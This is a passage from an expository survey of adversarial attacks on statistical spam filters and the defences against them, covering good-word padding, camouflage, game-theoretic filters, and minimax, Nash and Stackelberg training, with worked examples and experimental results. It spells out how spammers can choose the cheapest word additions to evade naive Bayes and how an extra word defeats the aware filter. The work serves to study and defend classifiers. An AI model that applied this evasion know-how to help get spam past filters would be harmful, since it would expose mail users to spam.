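Lowd and Meek added words to the spam in half of their test mail, retrained both filters on that half, and measured the result on the other half. They drew words at random from a list of 1,000 found by probing, and added them to each spam message until it passed the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they left the message unchanged. The attack with a list of the strongest words reduced blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much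 spam as they had before any attack.

This recovery is a favourable case for the defender because the attacker kept using the same list after the filter had been retrained on messages containing it. Lowd and Meek also chose the weight given to the new training messages by trying different values and keeping the one that worked best on test data. They did not report a separate false-positive rate for the retrained filters.

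Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, used a much larger collection of about half a million spam messages and as many legitimate ones from many sources. They mixed spam with portions of legitimate messages, which they called camouflage. According to Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, the four filters tested reached up to 98% accuracy on normal mail but only 50% to 75% on camouflaged messages. Training the filters on equal parts of normal and camouflaged mail, with the camouflaged messages all labelled as spam, improved accuracy on camouflaged messages.

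In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) studied how such training can harm legitimate mail, and Graham-Cumming summarised their results. They added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. Precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. At 67%, about one in three blocked messages is legitimate. Stern and colleagues proposed ignoring common words or treating them as neutral, but the filter then loses any evidence those words provide.

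### Judging the parts of a message separately

Jorgensen and colleagues looked for a defence that would not need attacked mail for training. Their filter divides a message into parts, estimates a probability pⱼ that each part is spam, and combines them as

P(spam | message) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

so that one guilty part is enough to condemn the whole message. In the most successful version, called split-term, the parts are the words typical of spam, the neutral words and the words typical of legitimate mail. If the guilty part has a probability of 0.9, the message as a whole cannot fall below 0.9, however many good words the spammer adds to the innocent part.

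They tested it on 36,674 messages from a public 2006 collection, sorted by date into eleven sets. They trained on one set and tested on the next. They padded half of the spam in each test set with up to 500 words from a list of 1,000, and adjusted every filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. About a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features the filters used. The table shows the share of all spam that each filter caught.

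| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split-half (top and bottom of the message) | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression, on whole messages | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine, on whole messages | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes, on whole messages | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Since half of the spam carried no added words, a filter that caught only 50% may have missed nearly every padded message.

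Split-term performs worse than logistic regression, the same kind of model without the splitting, when nobody is attacking. At the same precision, it missed 3.7% of the spam, against 1.4% for logistic regression. It also ranked a random spam above a random legitimate message 94.6% of the time, against 98.1%, so it would generally have to block more legitimate mail to catch as much spam. The four-word filter shows why. A pharmacist's note with "pills" and "meeting" scores 1.4 and passes, but if the filter scored only the guilty words, the note would score 2.9 and be quarantined. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the neutral and innocent words. Added words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam.

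When the attacker knew the training mail and the features, and added every useful good word to every spam message, the split-term filter caught 74.3% of the spam, but nearly a quarter of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Logistic regression caught 5.7% of the spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

The researchers also retrained the filters on spam with added words. Adding ten words to half of the training spam was enough to improve nearly every filter, although split-term got slightly worse. With 30 added words, the padding began to make spam easier to catch. They warned that retraining works only if later spam uses the same words as the training spam.

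### Buyers and countermoves

None of these experiments measured whether recipients would buy anything. A message with 500 stray words counted as a success if the filter accepted it, even if the recipient would delete it at a glance. Another participant in *spam classification breaker* described a rarely used trick, in which the spammer replies to the target's post on a public mailing list and quotes it in full. The quoted text would get the spam past the filter, but each message costs more to send than bulk mail and makes a poor sales pitch. In *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques*, Pu, Webb and colleagues (2006) proposed filtering messages by the websites they link to, because a spammer who wants customers must keep a working link. They published no test results with the proposal.

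The experiments also seldom let the spammer respond to the repaired filter. Jorgensen and colleagues tested one response to split-half. When they scattered the 500 good words through the message instead of appending them, the share of spam that split-half caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. They tried no comparable attack on split-term. An obvious one would be to write "pi11s" for "pills", which removes evidence from the spammy part of the message. But they left disguised words out of their study, as Lowd and Meek had done. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, but they did not test this by letting the attacker probe the retrained filter for a new list.

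## The 2004 game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter

Retraining repairs a spam filter only after some spam has got through. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues tried to adapt the filter in advance. They treated spam filtering as a game, worked out how a rational spammer would alter each message to get past naive Bayes, and designed a filter to catch the altered messages. It caught nearly all of them when the spammer could only add words and followed the predicted strategy exactly. The same equations imply that a spammer who departs from the strategy can get through, even by sending the original message unchanged.

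### What each side gains and pays

A message x is either spam, marked +, or legitimate, marked −. The filter applies a rule C, and the spammer applies a rule A, which replaces a spam message x with A(x). Legitimate senders don't react to the filter, so A(x) = x for their mail. Each side wants the highest average utility over all messages:

filter: Σ P(x, y) [U_F(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

spammer: Σ P(x, y) [U_S(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

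P(x, y) is the probability that an unaltered message reads x and belongs to class y. U_F and U_S are the utilities of a verdict, given the true class. V(x) is the cost of measuring the filter's features, and W(x, A(x)) is the sum of the attacker's costs for each change. Measurement costs matter in fields such as counter-terrorism, where collecting one more fact can take many people and expensive equipment. They are close to zero for spam, so the experiments did not test that part of the model.

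Dalvi and colleagues used these utilities in their experiments:

| Outcome | Filter | Spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam accepted | −1 | 20 |
| Legitimate message accepted | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate message blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The utilities fix the filter's threshold. Blocking pays when the probability of spam, divided by the probability of legitimate mail, exceeds

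[U_F(−, −) − U_F(+, −)] / [U_F(+, +) − U_F(−, +)]

where the first sign in each bracket is the verdict and the second is the true class. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the ratio must exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, which means a probability of spam above 84.6%. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise the required ratio to 50.5 and 500.5. The four-word filter has a threshold of 2.5 in logarithms, or a ratio of 12.2, which corresponds to a penalty of about 23.

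### Why the players take turns

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem that one always exists in a simplified version of their game, where every alteration of a message either lowers the spammer's payoff by one unit or is impossible, but they omit the proof for lack of space. An algorithm can find this equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of possible messages, but that number doubles with every word in the filter's vocabulary. Both players would also need to know the exact probability of every message.

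The general game is far larger. Four words allow 2⁴ = 16 messages, and a filter may accept or block each one, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible filters. With ten words there are 1,024 messages, and the number of possible filters has 309 digits. The best general methods that Dalvi and colleagues knew of could take time exponential in the number of strategies, which is doubly exponential in the number of words. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) faced the same growth in a later model and avoided it by proving, in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, that filters with a few parameters are enough at equilibrium.

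Another reason Dalvi and colleagues set equilibria aside was that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally. They thought this highly unrealistic for spammers, and the theory gives no guidance when the opponent doesn't play that way. They left the general question open and had the players take turns. The filter first learns from unaltered mail as if no spammer would react. The spammer then makes the best reply to that filter, and the filter makes the best reply to the spammer.

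Most of their analysis stops after one move by each side. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, later objected that each player adapts only once, and computed all the Nash equilibria of a related game.

### The spammer's cheapest disguise

The spammer starts with a message that the filter blocks. Its score exceeds the threshold by some amount, which Dalvi and colleagues call the gap. For the message with "free" and "pills" the gap is 4.9 − 2.5 = 2.4. Each possible change lowers the score by a known amount and has a known cost, and the spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. In symbols, the problem is to

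minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) δᵢᵥ

subject to Σᵢ Σᵥ Lᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x), and Σᵥ δᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for every feature i

where δᵢᵥ is 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value v and 0 otherwise, Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) is the cost of that change, and Lᵢᵥ is the amount by which it lowers the score. The last condition prevents the spammer from giving one feature two values at once. This is an integer linear program: every expression is a weighted sum, and the unknowns must be whole numbers.

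Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum-cost camouflage of x. The spammer sends it only if it costs less than the gain from getting the message accepted, and otherwise sends x unchanged. In the experiments, this gain is 20. If each added word costs one unit, "meeting" and "thesis" close the gap of 2.4 at a cost of 2, so the spammer sends the camouflaged message.

When all words cost the same, the spammer can add the strongest legitimate words, in order, until the message passes. When costs differ, choosing words one at a time can miss the lowest-cost combination, even if the spammer always picks the word that lowers the score most per unit of cost. Suppose that each letter costs one unit and that the filter also scores "agenda" at −1.5. The spammer would first pick "agenda", which lowers the score by 1.5 for six letters, and then "meeting", which lowers it by 1.5 for seven. Together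 they close the gap for 13 letters. But "agenda" and "thesis" also close it, lowering the score by 2.5 for only 12 letters.

The knapsack problem has the same difficulty. Someone packing a bag has to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and taking the items with the best value per kilogram first can leave part of that limit unused. In the spammer's version, the goal is to reach a required total value with the least weight. Dalvi and colleagues note that the knapsack problem can be translated into the spammer's problem, which is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

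Dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones, gets round this in practice. The spammer rounds all score changes to whole units. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w units using only the first i features. Then

F(i, w) = minᵥ [Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) + F(i − 1, w − Lᵢᵥ)]

where one option for v is to leave the feature alone, at no cost and with no effect. F is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if w is still positive when no features remain.

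In the example, the gap is 24 units, each a tenth of a point. The method considers the words in the order "thesis", "agenda", "meeting". Without "meeting", the spammer needs both of the other words, so F(2, 24) = 12 letters. Adding "meeting" covers 15 of the 24 units with seven letters, and either remaining word covers the other nine with six more, for a total of 13. The method keeps the smaller total, 12.

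The running time is proportional to the gap, measured in units, times the total number of values the features can take. Smaller units make the answer more exact but the search slower. Dalvi and colleagues also have the spammer skip a message if even the best effect per unit of cost, sustained over the whole budget, would not close the gap. As with the blending attacks on PAYL, the problem's worst-case hardness gives the defender little protection.

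### The filter's reply

The attack alters only one of the quantities that naive Bayes needs. The share of spam stays the same, and so does the probability of each message under legitimate mail. What changes is the probability of seeing a given message x′ under spam, because some of the spam that now reads x′ started out as something else. Dalvi and colleagues replace the old probability with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

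The sum includes x′ itself if a spammer who had written x′ would have sent it unaltered.

Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that the message with "free", "pills", "meeting" and "thesis" has probability 0.00001 under legitimate mail and 0.00011 under spam. The ratio is 11, below the 12.2 needed to block it, so naive Bayes accepts the message. But a spammer whose original message has only "free" and "pills" would add "meeting" and "thesis" to it. If the original has probability 0.005 under spam, adding this to 0.00011 gives the four-word message a total spam probability of 0.00511, and the ratio rises to 511. The filter that takes the spammer's changes into account (the aware filter) blocks the message.

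The sum has two more terms, which raise the ratio further. A spam with "free", "pills" and "meeting" scores 3.4 and passes if the spammer adds only "thesis", and one with "free", "pills" and "thesis" passes if the spammer adds only "meeting". Both become the same four-word message.

With a real vocabulary, there are far too many possible original messages to try them all. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search by observing that an optimal disguise contains no unnecessary changes. If x′ is such a disguise, undoing any one change must produce a message that naive Bayes blocks. Removing "meeting" or "thesis" from the four-word message does this, so the spammer may have added either. Removing "pills" lowers the score to −0.5 and the message still passes, so "pills" must have been in the original.

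They also assume that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through another value. From this they prove that if the spammer would turn x into x′, he would do the same with any message that already has some of those changes. The messages one change away from x′ therefore give a quick lower bound on the extra probability, which Dalvi and colleagues found worked well enough in practice. In the example, if words occur independently, the two three-word spams have a combined probability of at least 0.0015, which is enough to block the message without counting the original.

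The printed algorithm contains a misprint that could mislead anyone who implements it. It uses the utility of accepted spam where the definition of expected utility requires the penalty for blocking legitimate mail.

The aware filter also accepts some messages that naive Bayes blocks. In the model, no spammer would send "free" and "pills" without a disguise, since adding one takes little effort. The corrected probability of that plain message under spam is therefore zero, and the aware filter accepts it. The pharmacist whose note contains only "pills" benefits too. Naive Bayes scores the note at 2.9 and blocks it, but the aware filter accepts it because a spammer with the same message would have added a word. The aware filter would also accept a careless spammer's undisguised advertisement.

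### Tests on Ling-Spam and Email-Data

Dalvi and colleagues used two collections of email. Ling-Spam contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. Email-Data contains 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spam messages. They divided each collection into ten parts for cross-validation and let the spammer alter messages in three ways.

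In one version, the spammer could add words at a cost of one unit each, which allowed about twenty words. In another, each added character cost 0.1 units, which allowed about 200 characters. In the last, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, at a cost of one unit each. A spammer selling something cheap might use a synonym to avoid the word "free".

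The table gives the results on Ling-Spam for each penalty. Each cell lists the number of spam messages missed, out of 481, and then the number of legitimate messages blocked, out of 2,412.

| Spammer's method | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Naive Bayes | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Added words | Naive Bayes | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Added words | Aware filter | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
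| Added words, priced by length | Naive Bayes | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Added words, priced by length | Aware filter | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Synonyms | Aware filter | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

With a penalty of 10, added words got every spam message past naive Bayes. The aware filter reduced the number missed to 93, one fewer than before the attack. The equations imply that these two numbers should be close. Spam that naive Bayes already accepted needed no disguise, so the aware filter accepted it too, but it caught almost all the spam that the spammer disguised.

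Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack, probably because many words have no synonym that looks more innocent, but it was also harder to undo. At the same penalty, the aware filter cut missed messages from 408 to 164, still 70 more than naive Bayes missed before the attack. Dalvi and colleagues do not report checking whether the reworded messages still made sense as advertisements.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, repeated the attack on Ling-Spam with a spammer who could add only two words instead of twenty, and naive Bayes again missed all the spam. Their own filter, which also anticipates the attack, missed 5.7%. The attack may be easier on Ling-Spam because its legitimate mail comes from a single linguistics list, whose narrow subject supplies words that rarely occur in spam.

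Dalvi and colleagues plotted their results mainly as average utility, which can mislead. Ling-Spam is five-sixths legitimate, so a filter that accepted everything would score 0.67 out of 1. When the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000, naive Bayes scores only 0.54 on unaltered mail, because it blocks one such message. Under the added-word attack the aware filter scores 0.89 and naive Bayes 0.32, and about three-fifths of that difference comes from the same message. The counts of missed spam are much better evidence for the aware filter. On Email-Data, where most messages are spam, the attacks pushed the utility of naive Bayes below zero, but the aware filter still caught a large share of the spam.

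To imitate ordinary drift, they also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and used them to classify Email-Data. The results were only slightly worse than after training on Email-Data. Speed was not an obstacle either. Computing the filter's reply took less than five milliseconds per message, and the slowest step, the spammer's search when the penalty for each word depended on its length, took about half a second.

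In all of these tests, the spammer had exactly the costs, budget and method of choosing words specified in the filter's equations. The tests therefore show that the calculation works when its assumptions are true.

### Why the repeated game oscillates

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, in the version where the spammer adds words. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes filter on the current filter's labels and works out the smallest changes that would get the spam past this copy. The spammer starts from the original spam each time, not from the previous round's disguised messages. The defender labels the new mail with the aware filter, then trains the next naive Bayes model on that mail using those labels.

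The aware filter did better than naive Bayes in every round, but its utility kept alternating between two values. Dalvi and colleagues found this surprising at first, then traced it to the words the spammer was adding.

Suppose "meeting" and "thesis" are the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail in one round, so the spammer adds them to spam. After the defender retrains, they no longer disguise spam, and the spammer switches to "agenda" and "seminar" in the next round. In that round's mail, "meeting" and "thesis" again occur almost only in legitimate messages, so retraining on it restores their negative weights. The spammer can then return to them, and the cycle repeats.

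The cycle depends on each new model learning only from the latest round, so that it loses what the previous model had learned about the words then in use. A filter that kept mail from both rounds would have evidence against all four words. It might be harder to fool by alternating between words, although its weights for ordinary words would also get worse. The published experiment did not test such a filter.

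A later proof shows that such behaviour can also occur outside that one mail collection. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier that retrains after every attack, on the attacked data alone. The attacker may shift each feature by up to ε. If a feature's average is +μ in one class and −μ in the other, and μ is smaller than ε, the attacker can swap the signs of the two averages. With μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, for example, the averages can move to −0.2 and +0.2. The retrained classifier then reverses the sign of the feature's weight, the attacker shifts the feature in the other direction, and the next classifier reverses the sign again.

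Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough such features and the training penalises large weights strongly enough. Unlike their attacker, the spammer of 2004 could alter only spam and faced a penalty for each word, so the proof parallels the oscillation on Ling-Spam but does not strictly explain it. In both cases, though, each side responds perfectly to the opponent's last move, and the defender still ends up relying on features that the attacker controls.

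### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that each side knows everything about the other. The spammer knows the filter's weights and threshold, and the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and budget. Dalvi and colleagues defend this assumption as standard in game theory. They concede that it is unlikely to be true in practice, but argue that each side can usually make a rough guess, and they leave the effect of wrong guesses to future work.

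Naveiro and colleagues tested what happens when a filter is built on a wrong guess about the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. They used 4,601 messages described by 54 words and a spammer who could add at most one word, and compared two filters that anticipate the attack. The first used a single value for the spammer's estimate and treated it as exact, while the second averaged over many possible values. When the spammer's real estimate was close to the single value, the two filters performed about equally well, provided that the second allowed for only a little uncertainty. As the real estimate moved further from that value, the first filter lost accuracy, while the second stayed above 89%.

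This comparison favoured the uncertain filter, because the researchers drew the deviations from the same family of distributions that it used. They recognised this and repeated the test with a different kind of deviation, and the uncertain filter again held up better, with an accuracy above 87%. Rough guesses are therefore a weaker defence than Dalvi and colleagues hoped, at least when the filter treats them as exact. But the test varied only one of the spammer's properties. A real filter also faces many spammers at once, each with different costs, and Dalvi and colleagues left this, among other extensions, to future work.

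The filter's reply also depends on clean training data. To work out which messages a spammer started from, it needs the probabilities of spam written with no filter to evade. Dalvi and colleagues state this assumption without arguing for it. It was already doubtful for ordinary mail by 2004, since spammers were padding their messages to fool earlier filters. A poisoning attack can also break it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* later demonstrated this for another type of classifier. The assumption also fails within the repeated game, because every model after the first learns from messages that the spammer has altered.

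Finally, the game requires the spammer to keep believing that the filter is naive Bayes. This is reasonable in a single exchange, because the spammer moves before the aware filter exists. It is harder to accept in the repeated game. Dalvi and colleagues defend it there by pointing out that the naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the aware filter it had learned from, so the spammer was not responding to a weakened filter. But two filters can make equally few errors on one batch of mail and still classify new messages differently.

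They do differ on messages with more disguise than necessary. Here the filter again scores "agenda" at −1.5, and every added word costs one unit. A spammer who adds "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda" to the message with "free" and "pills" lowers its score to 0.9. Removing any one of the three would still leave the message under the threshold, so no spammer following the predicted strategy would have sent it. The aware filter therefore adds nothing to the message's probability under spam and accepts it. The spammer defeats the defence by adding one extra word, which raises the cost from 2 to 3 against a gain of 20.

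A spammer could discover this without understanding the equations, by sending a few test messages with varying amounts of padding. The published tests don't cover a spammer who does this, or one who sends the plain message. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, criticised the continued attack on naive Bayes and looked instead for an equilibrium at which neither side would want to change. Dalvi and colleagues had already named the spammer's best reply to the aware filter as the next problem to solve, and said it was an open question how far analysis could predict the later replies.

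## Training against an anticipated attacker: minimax, Nash and Stackelberg models

Dalvi and colleagues designed their filter for a spammer responding to naive Bayes, and one extra word was enough to defeat it. Later researchers looked for filters that would still work when the spammer adapted to them. The defender must then choose the filter's weights and predict the spammer's response together, because the response depends on the weights.

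Researchers have used three kinds of model to train classifiers against an anticipated attacker. In a minimax model, the attacker does the classifier as much harm as possible. In a Nash model, the attacker pursues aims of its own, and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice.

Most of these models use a linear classifier. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is minus the threshold. The filter blocks a message if f(x) is positive. The margin y f(x) measures how far the message lies on the correct side of the boundary. In the four-word filter b is −2.5, so the spam with "free" and "pills" has a margin of 4.9 − 2.5 = 2.4. Training a support vector machine means minimising the hinge loss [1 − y f(x)]₊, where the subscript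 plus sign turns negative values into zero, plus a penalty on large weights.

### Preparing for the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier for an attacker who may delete up to K features from every message. Their objective is to

minimise over w: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max [1 − yᵢ f(x′ᵢ)]₊

where the maximum runs over every x′ᵢ that K deletions can produce from xᵢ, and C balances errors against large weights.

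For a fixed filter, the worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the margin. With K = 1, deleting "pills" lowers the spam's score from 4.9 to 2.0, so the message passes. A filter that gave "free" and "pills" a weight of 2.6 each would still block it, since either word alone exceeds the threshold. But this filter would also block any legitimate message that contains "free" and none of the other three words, which the original filter accepts.

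Training is harder, because each change to the weights can change the worst deletion. Globerson and Roweis got round this by rewriting the attacker's maximisation as a minimisation. If the features contribute a₁, a₂, … to a message's margin, the most that K deletions can remove is the smallest value of

K z + Σⱼ vⱼ, subject to z + vⱼ ≥ aⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0.

In the example, the contributions are 2.0 and 2.9. Setting z to 2.0 requires v to be 0 and 0.9, for a total of 2.9, which is the weight of "pills". Both sides now minimise, so standard software can solve the whole problem as one quadratic program. The program needs variables for every feature of every message, which limited it to about a thousand features and a thousand messages.

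The researchers tested the robust classifier on SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 messages, and on 5,000 messages from one author's mailbox. They trained on only 50 messages and deleted up to 50 features from each test message. On SpamBase, the robust classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine, even with nothing deleted. On the private mail, it outperformed the ordinary machine up to about 20 deletions, after which neither did better than labeling every message legitimate.

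These tests were weaker than the attack in the objective because the deletions were random. The researchers also chose K using separate mail with the same number of deletions as the test mail, so the defender knew roughly how strong the attack would be. The model doesn't cover adding words, the usual way to evade a spam filter. But it does let the attacker delete words like "meeting" from legitimate messages, which discourages the filter from relying on a few strong innocent words and should make those words less useful to spammers.

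*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) extended the approach from deletions to any set of changes for which a program can find the worst case. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) approximated the problem with a linear program and adapted the Perceptron, which corrects its weights after each mistake.

### The most that a bounded change can do

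The effect of the worst change to a linear classifier has a simple formula if features can take any value, such as a word's share of the text. Suppose the attacker adds a change d whose size ‖d‖ is at most ε. The new margin is

y (w·(x + d) + b) = y f(x) + y w·d

The attacker chooses d to make the last term as negative as possible. Since d and −d have the same size, the sign of y makes no difference, and the margin falls by

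max {w·d : ‖d‖ ≤ ε} = ε‖w‖\*

where ‖w‖\*, the dual norm of w, is the largest value of w·u over all u of size at most 1. What it comes to depends on how one measures the size of a change. The table applies three common measures to the four-word filter. The last column gives the smallest ε that gets the spam with "free" and "pills" accepted, which is its margin of 2.4 divided by the dual norm.

| Measure of a change | Worst change | Dual norm of the weights | Value | ε needed |
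|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature | Move every feature by ε against its weight | Sum of absolute weights | 7.4 | 0.32 |
| Euclidean distance | Move directly against w | Euclidean length | 3.96 | 0.61 |
| Total change to all features | Spend it all on the heaviest word | Largest absolute weight | 2.9 | 0.83 |

If words can only be present or absent, the attacker has fewer options, so the formula still gives an upper limit on the damage.

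Hinge loss never falls when the margin shrinks, so the defender can put the worst change straight into the training objective:

minimise Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖\*]₊

This resembles regularisation, the penalty on large weights that designers add to keep a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the two are identical in one case. Their attacker has a single budget c for the whole training set, and no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly. The worst total loss is then

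Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)]₊ + c‖w‖\*

A change of size s raises one message's hinge loss by at most s‖w‖\*, so an attacker with total budget c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖\*. Because the classes overlap, every classifier misclassifies at least one message, and an attacker who uses the whole budget on that message can raise the loss by exactly c‖w‖\*.

An ordinary regularised filter is therefore already robust, but only to a weak attacker, since a real spammer can alter every message. The result also helps explain why Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter took more words to evade after they retrained it with a stronger preference for small weights. The form of the penalty also matters. If each added word counts towards a spammer's limit on total change, the matching penalty is on the largest weight, the kind that Dekel and Shamir used. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights tends to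 leave a few heavy ones, which makes evasion easier for this spammer.

### Attackers with aims of their own

Minimax training treats the game as zero-sum, so that whatever the filter loses, the attacker gains. But a spammer wants sales, and gains nothing from many of the errors that hurt the filter's owner. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, gave each player a separate cost function. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, developed the model further. In their version based on logistic regression, the costs are

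filter: Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_F ½‖w‖²

sender: Σᵢ kᵢ ℓ(w·x′ᵢ, −1) + ρ_S (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where n is the number of training messages, x′ᵢ is the altered form of message xᵢ, and ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + e^(−yz)) is a smooth relative of the hinge loss. The weights cᵢ and kᵢ give the importance of each message to the two players. One "sender" stands for all senders, honest or not, and wants every message to look legitimate. A large ρ_S makes changes expensive.

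At a Nash equilibrium, the filter's weights w minimise its objective given the altered messages, and the altered messages minimise the sender's objective given w. An equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and the players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. It is unique if the two losses also have the same curvature and the penalties are strong enough. When all messages matter equally, the logistic version has a unique equilibrium if ρ_F ≥ 1/ρ_S. The less the sender is penalised for altering messages, the more strongly the designer must penalise large weights to meet this condition.

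The 2009 paper had claimed that the equilibrium was unique under other conditions, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. In the 2012 tests, repeated runs from random starting points reached the same equilibrium whenever the new condition held, and also when the penalties were up to four times weaker than the condition required. With still weaker penalties, some runs reached different equilibria or none.

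Several equilibria are a problem because the players cannot agree on one. Suppose a filter can recognise honest newsletters by a mark in the subject line or at the foot of the message, and senders have room for only one mark. Either place works if both sides choose it. If the filter checks the subject line while senders mark the foot, it blocks the newsletters and both sides lose, although each is following an equilibrium strategy. Brückner and colleagues point out that the loss from such a mismatch can be arbitrarily large. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) extends the Nash model to players who choose their strategies at random.

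### Moving first

A filter's owner can sometimes do better by committing to a setting that the spammer can see. Suppose a spam campaign costs 8 to run and earns the spammer 1 for each message delivered. The ordinary setting lets 10 messages through and the strict setting 6. Each delivered spam message lowers the owner's payoff by 1, and the strict setting lowers it by another 5 because it blocks legitimate mail. Each cell gives the owner's payoff, then the spammer's.

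| | Campaign | No campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary setting | −10, +2 | 0, 0 |
| Strict setting | −11, −2 | −5, 0 |

If both choose at the same time, the owner prefers the ordinary setting whatever the spammer does, so the spammer runs the campaign and the owner gets −10. If the owner moves first and picks the strict setting, the campaign would lose money, so the spammer stays out and the owner gets −5. This works only if the owner keeps the strict setting. With the spammer gone, the owner would gain 5 by relaxing the filter, and a spammer who expects this will wait for it to happen.

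Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the filter the first mover, since spammers can probe a filter that is already in use. Writing θ_F and θ_S for the costs of the filter and the sender, and X′ for the altered messages, their objective is to

minimise over w: max θ_F(w, X′), where X′ ranges over the replies that minimise θ_S(w, X′)

The maximum covers ties. If several replies suit the sender equally well, the filter prepares for the one that hurts it most.

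Bilevel problems, in which one optimisation is nested inside another, are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplified the problem by letting the sender move a message anywhere in feature space. If the sender's loss is also smooth and convex, the best reply to a filter is unique and shifts each message in the direction opposite to w. In the simplest version, the sender's loss is the score itself, so with equal message weights every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_S.

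For the four-word filter, ‖w‖² is 15.66. With ρ_S = 10, the spam's score drops from 4.9 to 3.3, and the filter still blocks the message. With ρ_S = 5, the score drops to 1.8 and the message passes. Training against this sender amounts to requiring a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

In *A Game Theoretical Model for Adversarial Learning* (2009), Liu and Chawla instead let the spammer move first, as did Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton. In the table above, this gives the same result as simultaneous moves. Brückner and Scheffer objected that this order makes the filter's task too easy, because the filter only has to train on mail that the spammer has already altered. The order is more plausible for a filter that keeps retraining on the mail it receives.

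In *Classifier Evaluation and Attribute Selection against Active Adversaries* (2011), Kantarcioglu and colleagues proposed ranking features by how well they work at equilibrium, after the attacker has adapted. Suppose the hour of sending identifies 95% of today's spam and a link to a shop identifies 85%. Spammers can freely change the hour, but they lose sales without the link. Ordinary feature selection would pick the hour, while selection at equilibrium would pick the link.

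### Tests on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four mail collections. One came from an e-mail provider (169,612 messages, 2007–2010), one from public mailing lists with spam added (128,117, 1999–2006), one from their own mail (108,178, 2005–2010), and one from a public spam-filtering competition (75,496, 2007). They trained each filter 20 times on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on the later mail, divided chronologically into 20 blocks. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines precision with the share of spam caught and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

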